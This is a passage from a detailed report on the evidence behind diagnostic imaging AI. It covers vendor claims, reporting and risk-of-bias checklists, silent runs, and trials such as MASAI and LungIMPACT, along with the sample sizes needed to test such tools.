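| Important discrepancies | With First Read | Without | Relative reduction | Fewer per 100 reports |
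|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 2.4% | 4.4% | 45% | 2.0 |
| Chest X-ray | 3.3% | 4.8% | 31% | 1.5 |

The 45% reduction amounts to two reports in a hundred, which sounds smaller but would matter a great deal across a hospital's yearly scans. The graders did not know which reports involved AI, which is a strength. But the comparison is fair only if the two groups of cases were equally difficult and the radiologists who wrote the reports were equally skilled, and a reader needs the full methods to check that. The grade also records whether a second radiologist agreed, so a report would count as a success if both radiologists missed the same tumour.

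First Read is still investigational. In June 2026, Aidoc (2026) announced that the FDA had given First Read Breakthrough Device Designation for four life-threatening findings on chest X-rays. This designation is meant to get devices to patients sooner and is separate from clearance. Aidoc calls the foundation model beneath First Read "clinically validated" in the headline section of the press release, and states in a note at the end that the FDA has neither cleared nor approved First Read itself.

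Such qualifications are easily lost when others report the news. Three days after the November announcement, Yesil (2026) repeated the 45% and 31% figures in *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors*, on a health-AI website, without the words "preliminary" or "investigational". Yesil does warn that fewer errors in reports do not necessarily mean better outcomes for patients.

Seven months earlier, another vendor had used nearly the same phrase in its usual sense. Rad AI's *First Peer-Reviewed Study to Evaluate AI-Generated Impressions* (2026) announced a paper in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. Both companies used the term correctly by the standards of their field, but a hospital manager who read both press releases could reasonably conclude that the two studies had passed the same check.

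### Does preprint status itself change what clinicians do?

None of these experiments and surveys compared doctors who were told that the evidence for a tool was a preprint with doctors who were told that a journal had reviewed it, so they can't show that preprint status itself alters clinicians' trust or behaviour. The 11 radiologists who mentioned peer-reviewed evidence were stating a preference, and nobody observed whether they acted on it.

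The indirect evidence is mixed. The briefing that reassured the primary care doctor and some readers' assumption that commercial software must be sensitive both suggest that what people hear about a tool affects how they use it. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even when told that the system was unreliable. If such a direct warning failed, the word "preprint" on a paper the doctor may never have opened is unlikely to have much effect.

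A fairly simple experiment could test how untested claims affect trust. Researchers could give several groups of radiologists the same program and the same scans, and vary only what they are told about the evidence, such as whether it comes from a preprint or a journal article and whether the program was tested at one hospital or ten. They would then count how often each group followed wrong advice and how often it rejected right advice. Varying the two descriptions separately would show which of them doctors respond to.

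If neither description made much difference, clearer labels would do little to protect patients once the software was in use, and the decision to install it would matter more. Few doctors who use these tools take part in that decision. In the British survey, 82% of the screening readers had never been involved in buying similar software.

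## What must a diagnostic AI study report, and how is its bias judged?

A hospital deciding whether to install a diagnostic AI program has to rely mostly on what researchers and companies have written about it. Two kinds of standard can help its staff read those papers. A reporting guideline is a checklist of what a study must disclose, and a risk-of-bias tool is a set of questions for judging whether a study's design could distort its result. A study can disclose everything on the checklist and still have a high risk of bias.

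Researchers often confuse reporting checklists with tools for judging bias. *Diagnostic accuracy of ovarian cancer using convolutional neural network*, a systematic review from April 2026, criticises CLAIM, the reporting checklist for imaging AI, for having no scoring system for risk of bias. Tejani and colleagues, who wrote the current version, point out that CLAIM was never meant for scoring, although several teams have used it that way.

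### Which standard applies to which study

Experts agree on most of these standards through a Delphi survey, in which a large group votes on candidate items in several rounds and sees the earlier results before voting again. For the 2024 update of CLAIM, 72 people completed two rounds. For *PROBAST+AI*, a tool for judging prediction models, Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds and generally kept an item only if at least 80% of respondents agreed with it. The lists therefore record what experts think is important, which is weaker than evidence that a particular item improves research.

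| Standard | What it is for | Year | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Reporting a study of diagnostic accuracy | 2025 | Whether the software improves care |
| CLAIM | Reporting a study of imaging AI | 2020, updated 2024 | Radiomics (measurements computed from images); no item of its own on the decision threshold |
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting a study that builds or tests a prediction model | 2024 | Effects on doctors and patients |
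| DECIDE-AI | Reporting early, small-scale clinical use | 2022 | Large trials |
| SPIRIT-AI | Writing the protocol for a trial | 2020 | The trial's results |
| CONSORT-AI | Reporting a finished trial | 2020 | Studies that are not trials |
| PROBAST+AI | Judging prediction models and the tests of them | 2025 | Failure analysis; availability of code |
| QUADAS-3 | Judging studies of diagnostic accuracy | 2026 | Applies to all diagnostic tests, not AI in particular |
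| QUADAS-AI | Judging studies of AI diagnostic accuracy | Protocol 2024; no final version listed by September 2026 | – |

One study can fall under several reporting standards. A team that measures how accurately a network finds fractures would use STARD-AI for the accuracy study and CLAIM for the details of imaging and training. The team would add TRIPOD+AI if it presented the network as a way to predict each patient's risk.

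STARD-AI was published on 15 September 2025, according to *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, its entry in the EQUATOR Network's main catalogue of such guidelines. Studies published earlier could not have followed it. Its 2021 protocol, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, warned that researchers had published much of the evidence on diagnostic algorithms without any guideline written for AI. In April 2026, the ovarian cancer review still described STARD-AI as in preparation.

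### What the items can expose

*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has 40 items and CLAIM has 44. PROBAST+AI has 34 questions, 16 on how a team developed its model and 18 on how it tested the model. The table lists the items and questions that matter most for images, and its PROBAST+AI numbers refer to the questions on testing. A dash means no item covers the point directly.

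| What to look for | STARD-AI | CLAIM | PROBAST+AI | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the images | 9–11 | 7, 8 | 1.1–1.3 | Untraceable collections; samples that are too easy |
| Split by patient | 15b, in part | 20 | 4.5 | Leakage |
| Reference standard | 12, 16, 17b | 14–18 | 3.1–3.4 | Unconfirmed or inconsistent labels |
| Threshold | 15c | – | – | A cut-off chosen after seeing the results |
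| External test | 15b, 29 | 33 | – | Accuracy that holds only at the original hospital |
| Subgroup results | 21, 23 | 36–38 | – | A good average that hides poor results for some patients |
| Failures | 23, 30 | 39 | – | Shortcuts; types of disease that the model misses |
| Code, data and model | 40a | 43 | – | Processing errors that the text leaves out |

**Source of the images.** Under STARD-AI, authors state whether the images came from routine care, were collected for the study or came from an open repository. Under CLAIM, they also explain how well the images match the model's intended patients, and whether they took consecutive patients, a random sample or a convenience sample. STARD-AI requires more detail on whether the sample was easy to classify. Authors report the range of severity among patients with the disease, the other diagnoses among patients without it, and whether the disease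 is as common in the data as in practice. If nobody in the group without the disease had any other lung disease, for example, readers can treat the reported specificity with caution.

A sentence stating that the data were split by patient can do a lot to rule out leakage between training and test images. CLAIM requires authors to state the level at which they split the data, and recommends splitting by patient or by a larger unit, such as hospital. The matching STARD-AI item covers training, testing and sample sizes but does not mention patients. Reviewers using PROBAST+AI look for evidence that the team avoided leakage, so a paper that never describes the split cannot be rated "yes". They also check that teams using cross-validation repeated every step of development in each round. A team would fail this check if it used all its patients to pick the most useful image features before starting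 cross-validation.

**Reference standard.** STARD-AI covers who labelled the images, how experienced they were, and whether they could see the model's output, which was a weakness of the Taiwanese screening study. CLAIM adds how far the labellers agreed with one another and whether software extracted any labels from written reports. PROBAST+AI reviewers judge whether the people who determined the outcome did so without knowing the predictors. This question suits imaging models poorly because the predictors come from the scan itself. Under a literal reading, a radiologist's label based on the X-ray fails, while a biopsy result passes. That reading is partly justified, because a model tested against radiologists' labels for the same images can at best match the radiologists, including their mistakes.

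Under STARD-AI, authors must define the threshold used to calculate sensitivity and specificity, explain why they chose it, and state whether they fixed it in advance. CLAIM has no such item, so a paper can satisfy all 44 CLAIM items without explaining how the team chose its threshold.

**External test.** Under CLAIM, authors who did no external test can say so and justify it in a sentence or two. STARD-AI requires those who did one to assess how the external data differ from the development data. A careful assessment would reveal if an "external" set was only a later edition of the same public benchmark. The closest PROBAST+AI question rules out only the crudest mistake, which is testing a model solely on its training data.

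**Subgroups and failures.** CLAIM calls for authors to describe the patients in each dataset, report performance for any demographic subgroups and identify the patients for whom the model works best and worst. The descriptions alone would have revealed that some COVID-19 datasets took positive images from adults and negative ones from children. Authors should also provide a table of predicted against actual diagnoses and consider showing examples of misclassified cases. A reader who saw that most of the missed collapsed lungs had no chest tube would suspect that the model was using the tube as a shortcut. The STARD-AI item on errors and fairness is weaker because it covers these analyses only "if undertaken". Moons and colleagues discuss fairness in their guidance on several questions but do not give it a question of its own.

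**Code, data and model.** Both checklists require a statement about whether these are available, including any restrictions, so a team can report this item fully by explaining that it will release nothing. Tejani and colleagues also want authors to deposit all their code in a public repository. Some faults can be found only in the code, such as a script that makes altered copies of the images before splitting them into training and test sets.

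Authors can leave gaps even in checklists they fill in themselves. The STARD-AI checklist quoted here, which accompanied a study based on acoustic features, gives a location in the paper for most items. The entries for the intended sample size, the analysis of errors and fairness, the protocol, and the availability of data and code are blank. A referee could have asked about each of these.

### How reviewers judge bias

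PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging risk of bias in prediction models, came out in March 2025 and replaces a 2019 version. It covers any model that estimates the probability of a health outcome or classifies patients, including software that detects disease on scans. Reviewers judge four areas: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. They answer questions about each area on a scale from "yes" to "no", or with "no information", and then rate its risk of bias as low, high or unclear. A single "no" does not require a rating of high.

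Moons and colleagues judge the quality of a model's development separately from the risk of bias in its test, because a badly built model can still have a trustworthy accuracy figure. Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia network on X-rays from two hospitals, and it learned to recognise the hospital, which is a fault of development. Its external score, however, came from patients whose X-rays were not used in training. That score is imprecise because few of those patients had pneumonia, but Moons and colleagues distinguish imprecision from bias, which is a systematic error in one direction.

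A study can be rated at low risk of bias even if nobody tested the model at another hospital. If the lack of an external test is the only serious concern, Moons and colleagues allow reviewers to change the overall rating from high to low, provided the team used a large dataset and some form of internal validation. This looks too generous for images. The same pneumonia network had a large dataset and a clean split by patient, yet its internal score was misleadingly high. A careful reviewer could still catch the problem through the questions on data sources. Reviewers also rate applicability, which is how well a study's patients and setting match the reviewer's intended use, and a hospital should read that rating alongside the one for bias.

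The usual tool for judging bias in diagnostic accuracy studies is QUADAS-2, from 2011. Guni, Sounderajah and colleagues (2024) reported in *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI* that just over half of the systematic reviews of AI accuracy they examined had used it. They planned to finish an AI version, QUADAS-AI, by the end of 2024, but it does not seem to have appeared. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, a scoping review from July 2026, lists it as in development, and in September 2026 it was still absent from the QUADAS team's list, the University of Bristol's *Relevant publications*.

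Some reviewers already report using QUADAS-AI. *Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning and Radiomics in Extracranial Carotid Plaque Detection*, a review from January 2026, describes it as a consensus-based tool and rates studies in the same four areas as QUADAS-2. The QUADAS team hasn't listed a final version of QUADAS-AI, so the ratings can't be based on one.

In February 2026 the team published QUADAS-3, a revision that covers all types of diagnostic test. The University of Bristol describes six phases, in which reviewers define the ideal accuracy trial for their question before they assess any real study. According to *Quadas-3* (2026), reviewers now rate each accuracy estimate separately instead of giving the whole study one rating. This suits imaging AI because many papers report higher accuracy in internal validation than in external validation, and the two estimates should get different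 ratings.

### How much authors report

*Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combines 33 reviews that made 1,458 assessments of studies against the 2020 version of CLAIM. Eighteen of the reviews, covering 993 studies, allowed for items that did not apply to a particular paper. In these reviews, studies reported an average of 63% of the applicable items, and the averages for individual reviews ranged from 41% to 81%.

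The team also examined 421 individual studies item by item. Each of the following was missing from at least half of the papers it applied to: how missing data were handled, how the sample size was chosen, how many patients were excluded, the characteristics of the patients in each part of the data, a measure of uncertainty, and an analysis of wrong answers. A hospital needs most of this information to judge whether a result would carry over to its own patients.

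The split by patient is missing from that list because the original reviewers marked the item "not applicable" in at least half of the 421 papers, so it did not count against those papers. Yet nearly every team that trains and tests a model has to divide its images. O'Shea, Sharkey and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies*, checked 186 papers on cancer imaging and exempted only the seven that tested an existing model. Some reviewers in the larger collection probably skipped the item when a paper did not mention it. If so, the compliance figures overstate how often papers reported the split, a detail that would reveal leakage.

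Other judgements are uncertain too. Of the 33 reviews, 28 had several people check the papers, but only three measured how consistent the ratings were. Reviewers often complained that judging whether a paper had reported an item well enough was a matter of opinion.

O'Shea and colleagues found much lower compliance, with a median of 40%. Their figure isn't comparable with the 63%, because they divided complex items into stricter parts and covered only papers from January 2016 to August 2020. All the papers were peer-reviewed. Only 27% gave the criteria for including patients, 25% defined the reference standard, and only one paper calculated how many patients it needed. In 49%, the authors had clearly tested the model on data not used to train or select it.

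In the 421 studies, compliance did not differ significantly between journal articles, preprints and conference papers, although Sivanesan and colleagues had found a clear gap between journals and preprints. The sample came from earlier reviews, which probably included few preprints, so a real difference could easily have been missed. Studies in the journals with the highest impact factors reported more.

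Of the 174 cancer-imaging studies that named their data sources, 45% used only public datasets, so other researchers could in principle obtain the same images. To repeat the experiment, they would also need the code and the exact split between training and test images. Another 49% used only local data, which privacy rules may prevent hospitals from sharing. In those cases, releasing the trained model would at least let other hospitals test it on their own patients.

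Researchers who study reporting differ in how they share their own data. The full dataset from the umbrella review of CLAIM is online, while O'Shea and colleagues offer their code and data on request.

### Studies of large language models

Studies of language models need to report extra details. A classifier with fixed settings normally gives the same score each time it receives the same image, but a language model generates its words partly at random, so its answer to the same question can change. Companies also change their models often, so "GPT-4" may refer to several versions. The prompt (the instructions typed into the model) partly takes the place of the code used in other studies.

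Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 radiology studies published between 30 November 2022 and the end of 2024. All named the model, but only 27.6% gave the exact version and 41.1% the full prompts. The largest group (44.3%) tested how well models handled radiology cases. Many others dealt with written reports, so the reporting figures do not describe diagnosis from images alone.

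The team compared papers from before and after 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM, a version of TRIPOD+AI for language models, appeared online.

| What the study reported | Before (124 studies) | After (122 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 26.6% | 28.7% |
| Date of access | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| Full prompts | 51.6% | 30.3% |
| Number of attempts per question | 27.4% | 18.0% |
| Settings that control randomness | 13.7% | 19.4% |

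Of these differences, only the fall in full prompts was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Some authors seem to have switched from full prompts to examples, since the share of papers with partial prompts rose from 25.8% to 40.2%, while the share with any prompts fell only from 77.4% to 70.5%. The comparison is also a poor test of the guideline, because many of the papers published in the last five months of 2024 were probably written before July.

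Suh and colleagues raise another problem similar to leakage. Developers train language models on huge amounts of public material, and 40.2% of the studies used publicly available test data. The training data may have included those cases, and perhaps their answers. A paper should therefore state where its test cases came from and whether they were online before the developer trained the model.

### Do checklists improve the studies or only the papers?

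A well-reported study can still have a weak design. In *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a July 2026 review of AI that looks for infection around dental implants, the studies reported 73.3% of the applicable CLAIM items on average, well above the field's average of 63%, and none reported less than 67.5%. But none of the studies had an external test or was registered.

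A score hides this if reviewers give one point per item, because a statement about funding then adds as much as a test at a second hospital. The scoring system that the ovarian cancer review calls for would make the problem worse unless some items counted for more. The umbrella review of CLAIM suggests weighting items by expert vote.

Collins (2025), lead author of the TRIPOD+AI guideline, argues in the talk *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction model studies using artificial intelligence* that a paper should give readers enough information to reach their own conclusions, and that it is often the only tangible evidence that a study took place.

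Judging bias also depends on what studies disclose. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of models that predicted this pregnancy complication mostly without images, used the older PROBAST instead of PROBAST+AI. Many of the included studies predated the new tool and did not report its AI-specific items, such as safeguards against leakage, so the reviewers expected its ratings to reflect missing information more than proven bias. Under the rules of PROBAST+AI, missing information should lead to a rating of "unclear", not "high", so the new tool might have worked if the reviewers had accepted many "unclear" ratings. Those ratings would not help a doctor choose between models, but they would accurately reflect what the papers report.

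The complaint that there are too many checklists is harder to answer. *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies*, a scoping review from December 2025, lists eight tools from 2020 alone, including CLAIM, MI-CLAIM and MINIMAR. Two more for language models appeared within seven weeks of each other in 2024. A team testing a language model on X-rays could now reasonably feel obliged to fill in STARD-AI and CLAIM, which together have 84 items, and then a language-model checklist. Many items overlap, so the team would describe its data sources and reference standard several times.

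Defenders reply that the tools do different jobs. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a guide from September 2026, warns researchers not to treat them as interchangeable, since some cover reporting and others assess the quality of methods. That difference justifies separate tools for accuracy studies, trials and bias, but not several tools for the same kind of study. Some guideline authors have begun to consolidate. TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI each replace an earlier version and cover both traditional statistical models and AI.

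### Has any checklist improved later research?

No study appears to show that any of these checklists led researchers to design better imaging studies, for example by adding more external tests. There is only weak evidence that they improved reporting. In the 421 studies from the CLAIM umbrella review, compliance was higher after the checklist came out in 2020 than before, but the raw number of reported items did not differ significantly, and compliance did not trend upward after 2020.

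Reporting was also improving before CLAIM could have had much effect. O'Shea and colleagues found that compliance rose slightly with year of publication among papers from 2016 to August 2020, and CLAIM had been available for only the last five months of that period. Some of the difference between earlier and later papers may therefore be due to that earlier trend.

According to the umbrella review, long-term studies have found slow but significant improvements in reporting under STARD, the older, general guideline for diagnostic accuracy on which STARD-AI builds. McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, also conclude that guidelines can make reporting more complete, especially when researchers know them well. TRIPOD+AI had no standard measure of adherence until the scoring system in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI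 guideline* (2025).

According to the umbrella review, radiology and medical-imaging journals recommend CLAIM more than any other AI guideline, but they rarely make any such guideline compulsory. Authors can ignore a recommendation and still be published, so the flat trend since 2020 may reflect weak enforcement as much as any weakness in the checklist.

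## What tests should come before routine clinical use?

A team can complete a reporting checklist for a model that nobody has tested on new patients. A model that scores well on internal data still needs several kinds of test before routine use. The later tests cost more, so it makes sense to stop a weak model early. The stopping points below are reasonable but not official.

| Stage | What it measures | What should stop the model |
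|---|---|---|
| External test | Accuracy at a fixed threshold on other hospitals' patients | More missed disease or false alarms than clinicians agreed to accept beforehand |
| Reader study | Doctors' decisions with and without the output | No gain for the doctors who would use it |
| Silent run | Accuracy and technical faults on a hospital's own new patients | Results far from those of the external test |
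| Supervised use | What clinicians do with the output | Serious errors that nobody catches, or false alarms that cost more time than the software saves |
| Trial | Care with the software against care without it | No benefit, or harm beyond a margin fixed in advance |
| Monitoring | Changes after installation | Drift beyond set limits, until someone finds the cause |

### Prostate MRI: an external test and a reader study

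*What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes an external test of PI-CAI-2B, a model for detecting clinically significant prostate cancer. Its developers trained it on 18,471 scans and then tested it on three other groups: 476 men with suspected cancer (AUC 0.86), 1,108 men from the STHLM3-MRI screening study (AUC 0.89) and 390 men from the IP1-PROSTAGRAM screening study (AUC 0.84).

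Judged by AUC alone, the model works about equally well in every group. The researchers also tried a threshold that gave a specificity of 88% to 90% and a sensitivity of 73% to 76%. At that threshold, the model detected about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists in STHLM3-MRI, but it more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In IP1-PROSTAGRAM, it detected about as many cancers as the radiologists and cut unnecessary biopsies by more than 19%. The group with the highest AUC had the worst biopsy result. A limit on unnecessary biopsies would have ruled out the model in STHLM3-MRI but not in IP1-PROSTAGRAM. The researchers call local validation and monitoring essential.

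*AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports a reader study of an earlier system from the same research consortium. Sixty-one radiologists, 27 of them non-experts, assessed scans from 360 men at 53 centres in 17 countries. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC all rose with the software, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Multinational Study Reaffirms Value of Adjunctive AI for Prostate MRI*. However, 122 of the 360 men had clinically significant cancer, a much higher share than in a screening programme. Because the study tested the earlier system, it is also only indirect evidence about PI-CAI-2B. In June 2026, MedImaging International's *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation* reported the launch of an international trial to test whether AI can match expert radiologists on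 prostate MRI scans.

### Silent runs: a file format and 55 aneurysms

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that silent trials have received less attention than building algorithms or formally evaluating them in the clinic. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, show why skipping this stage can be risky. Their model uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage, will need surgery. On held-out images it had an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%.

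From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients without showing clinicians its output. The model flagged all 523 kidneys, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. Its AUC was 0.50.

Kwong and colleagues first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had a different mix of left and right kidneys. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, as the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, the AUC rose to 0.85, though specificity was still only 32%. They then retrained the model with these images included and collected a second silent set of 711 kidneys, on which it reached an AUC of 0.91, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%. An external test on files that researchers had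 already converted to JPEG would have missed the fault.

A larger silent run was published in September 2026, although the coverage did not call it one. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) reports how an FDA-cleared Aidoc program for finding brain aneurysms performed on 3,856 CT scans of blood vessels at Northwell Health, an American hospital group. The radiologists read every scan without seeing the program's results, yet the headline says that AI helps radiologists detect more aneurysms.

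| | Radiologists | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 71.8% | 84.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 92.7% | 78.2% |

The software detected 55 cases that the radiologists had not reported, which would be a 39% increase, so the radiologists found about 141 cases and there were about 196 in all. The software would then have found about 166 of them and missed about 30 that the radiologists caught. It would also have raised roughly 46 false alarms, against about 11 from the radiologists. If the radiologists had seen the output, they would have had up to about 100 extra flags to consider, a little over half of them correct. The 39% assumes that they would have accepted every correct flag, which doctors in experiments don't do.

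The 141 cases that radiologists found and the 55 that only the software found add up to the full total of 196, so the count seems to include no aneurysms that both missed. Some probably existed, in which case both sensitivities are too high.

### Supervised use

Once clinicians can see the software's output, tests should examine what they do with it. The DECIDE-AI guideline covers how to report this stage, and most examples are small. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a twelve-month evaluation at one Scottish site, which compared care before and after the hospital introduced chest X-ray software. Among 68 patients with lung cancer, the mean time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51. But the hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and a member of staff to guide patients through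 the process, so the evaluation could not show how much of the gain came from the AI. Costs rose by £3.59 per X-ray. At another British hospital, the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6, but that hospital also redesigned the whole service.

Before-and-after comparisons can reveal practical problems, but they are a weak way to measure benefit. Woznitza and colleagues' LungIMPACT trial gives better evidence of how people handle the software's output, because reporting staff could see its marks on every X-ray. The software and the written report disagreed on at least one finding in 28,261 of 93,326 X-rays (30.3%). Experts reviewed 26,505 of these X-rays and recommended some action in 4,994 (19%). (The paper's abstract gives 6,750, which appears to include the 1,756 cases that nobody reviewed.) On the reviewed X-rays, the software's positive marks were wrong about twice as often as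 they were right.

Staff said they could dismiss most false marks quickly, which is reassuring about workload but less so about safety. Of the 558 patients who had lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the software marked as abnormal but staff reported as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-ray was both marked and reported as abnormal. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few clear errors by the reporting staff. The software can mark any of 29 kinds of finding, so some of the 53 X-rays may have been marked for something unrelated to the cancer.

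### MASAI: a trial with a good result

The Swedish MASAI trial is the most informative randomised test of imaging AI so far. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard Swedish breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University.

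The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. A less accurate reading process would miss more of these cancers. The researchers aimed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
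| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above (mostly larger than 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |

The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI group narrowly passed, because the upper end of the interval is below 1.20. At that upper end, an 18% rise would mean about three more interval cancers for every 10,000 women. The result does not show that AI prevents interval cancers (p = 0.41). The cancer news site ecancer reported that the software "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The same caution applies to the lower numbers of invasive and larger tumours.

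The gain in detection is more certain. Screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, as calculated from the sensitivities and interval-cancer rates. Yet interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the 1.4 extra cancers would not have surfaced within the two years. Some would have appeared at a later screening, and earlier treatment might help those women. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them only exposes women to unnecessary treatment. The trial has not yet shown how many there are of each. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. This makes it somewhat less likely that many of the extra cancers were harmless.

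The software also cut screen reading by 44%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, which described MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results at the time. That saving depends on Sweden's practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram, because a programme that uses one has no second reading to drop. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial does not support using software to clear mammograms without a radiologist.

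### LungIMPACT: a trial with no effect

LungIMPACT tested whether software can speed up the diagnosis of lung cancer by moving suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the reading queue. Five hospital trusts in England took part from July 2023 to December 2024, using the program qXR. Woznitza and colleagues randomised days instead of patients. On some days the program sent suspicious X-rays for immediate review, and on others they stayed in the normal queue.

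| Median time from X-ray to | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Written report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the first of these differences was statistically significant. The wait for CT scans was long because many of them were unrelated to the original X-ray. Among scans done within 14 days, the median wait was 8 days in both groups. The stage of the cancers at diagnosis did not differ either.

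The software sped up reporting, as its makers promised, by about 13 hours. But patients in England typically waited about 15 days for a chest CT, so saving half a day made little difference. In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported X-rays at once and could send patients for a CT the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, although that trial included only 49 cancers. The important thing seems to be having a CT slot ready when the report arrives.

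The null result is strong for time to CT, where the confidence interval runs from 7% faster to 2% slower. It is weaker for time to diagnosis, where the interval runs from 17% faster to 16% slower. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 16% cut, from 63 days to 53, so the data do not quite rule out the effect they were looking for. The trial also did not compare AI with no AI, since staff in both groups could see the program's marks.

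After a 2024 conference talk on the interim results, AuntMinnie published a story that was more hopeful than the final results, titled *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing*. A hospital that bought the feature because of that story would have paid for something that proved unnecessary in the full trial.

### The three-phase ladder, and whether its numbers work

Abulibdeh and colleagues, who found that few cleared devices have a registered trial, propose that regulators require evidence in three phases, roughly as they do for drugs.

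- Phase 0, before clearance: tests on stored data from diverse patients, with compulsory reporting of who those patients were.
- Phase 1, around clearance: prospective studies of at least 500 patients in real clinical work, at one or more sites, with safety and usability as the main outcomes.
- Phase 2, after clearance: trials at several centres with at least 2,000 patients, measuring outcomes that matter to patients and analysing subgroups chosen in advance.

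The order makes sense, but the numbers are harder to defend. Abulibdeh and colleagues justify the minimum of 500 by pointing out that 73.5% of existing registered trials fall short of it. The fact that many trials are small does not show that 500 is enough.

That depends on what a study is meant to measure. Only diseased patients tell you anything about sensitivity. To estimate a sensitivity *Se* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a study needs about

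*n* = 1.96² × *Se* × (1 − *Se*) / *d*²

patients with the disease. This is where the 140 or so patients for a hospital's own test come from, since a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five percentage points give 139. Dividing by the prevalence gives the total number of patients to enrol.

| Setting | Share with the disease | Patients needed for 139 cases | Cases among 500 | Cases among 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
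| Prostate reader study (Twilt and colleagues) | 34% | 410 | 169 | 678 |
| Brain aneurysms on routine CT (Northwell) | about 5% | 2,700 | 25 | 102 |
| Lung cancer on chest X-rays from general practice (LungIMPACT) | 0.6% | 23,000 | 3 | 12 |

With only three cancers, a program that found all of them could still have a true sensitivity anywhere from 29% to 100%. A Phase 1 study of this size would therefore be too small to judge whether a lung cancer detector misses cancers, and Abulibdeh and colleagues' hope that 500 patients could reveal differences between subgroups is unrealistic for most screening tools.

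The proposed Phase 1 is meant to test safety and usability, and 500 patients are enough to test some of that. If a technical failure affects one patient in a hundred, a study of 500 has a 99% chance of encountering it at least once. The estimate of the false-alarm rate would also be fairly precise, because nearly all the patients would be healthy. The Toronto kidney model's fault would have shown up in the first few dozen patients.

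The figure of 2,000 patients has a similar problem. With 1,000 patients in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in some bad outcome from 10% to about 6.5%. Few AI image readers will reduce a bad outcome by a third. In MASAI, groups of 1,000 women would have had only one or two interval cancers each, and the researchers needed more than 100,000 women to rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers. LungIMPACT's planners calculated that they needed 265 cancers in each group, which meant about 100,000 X-rays.

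A better rule would set the number of diseased patients, or of outcome events, and calculate the total from the prevalence. It would also apply to Phase 0, which has no minimum even though rare cases are easiest to collect from stored scans. Seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester took roughly this approach to sample size in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. Two months of silent running covered 13,802 X-rays, which would have contained only about 138 visible cancers, and there was no time to wait for the diagnoses. The team therefore used those X-rays to estimate false alarms and estimated sensitivity from 1,282 earlier patients in the regional cancer registry.

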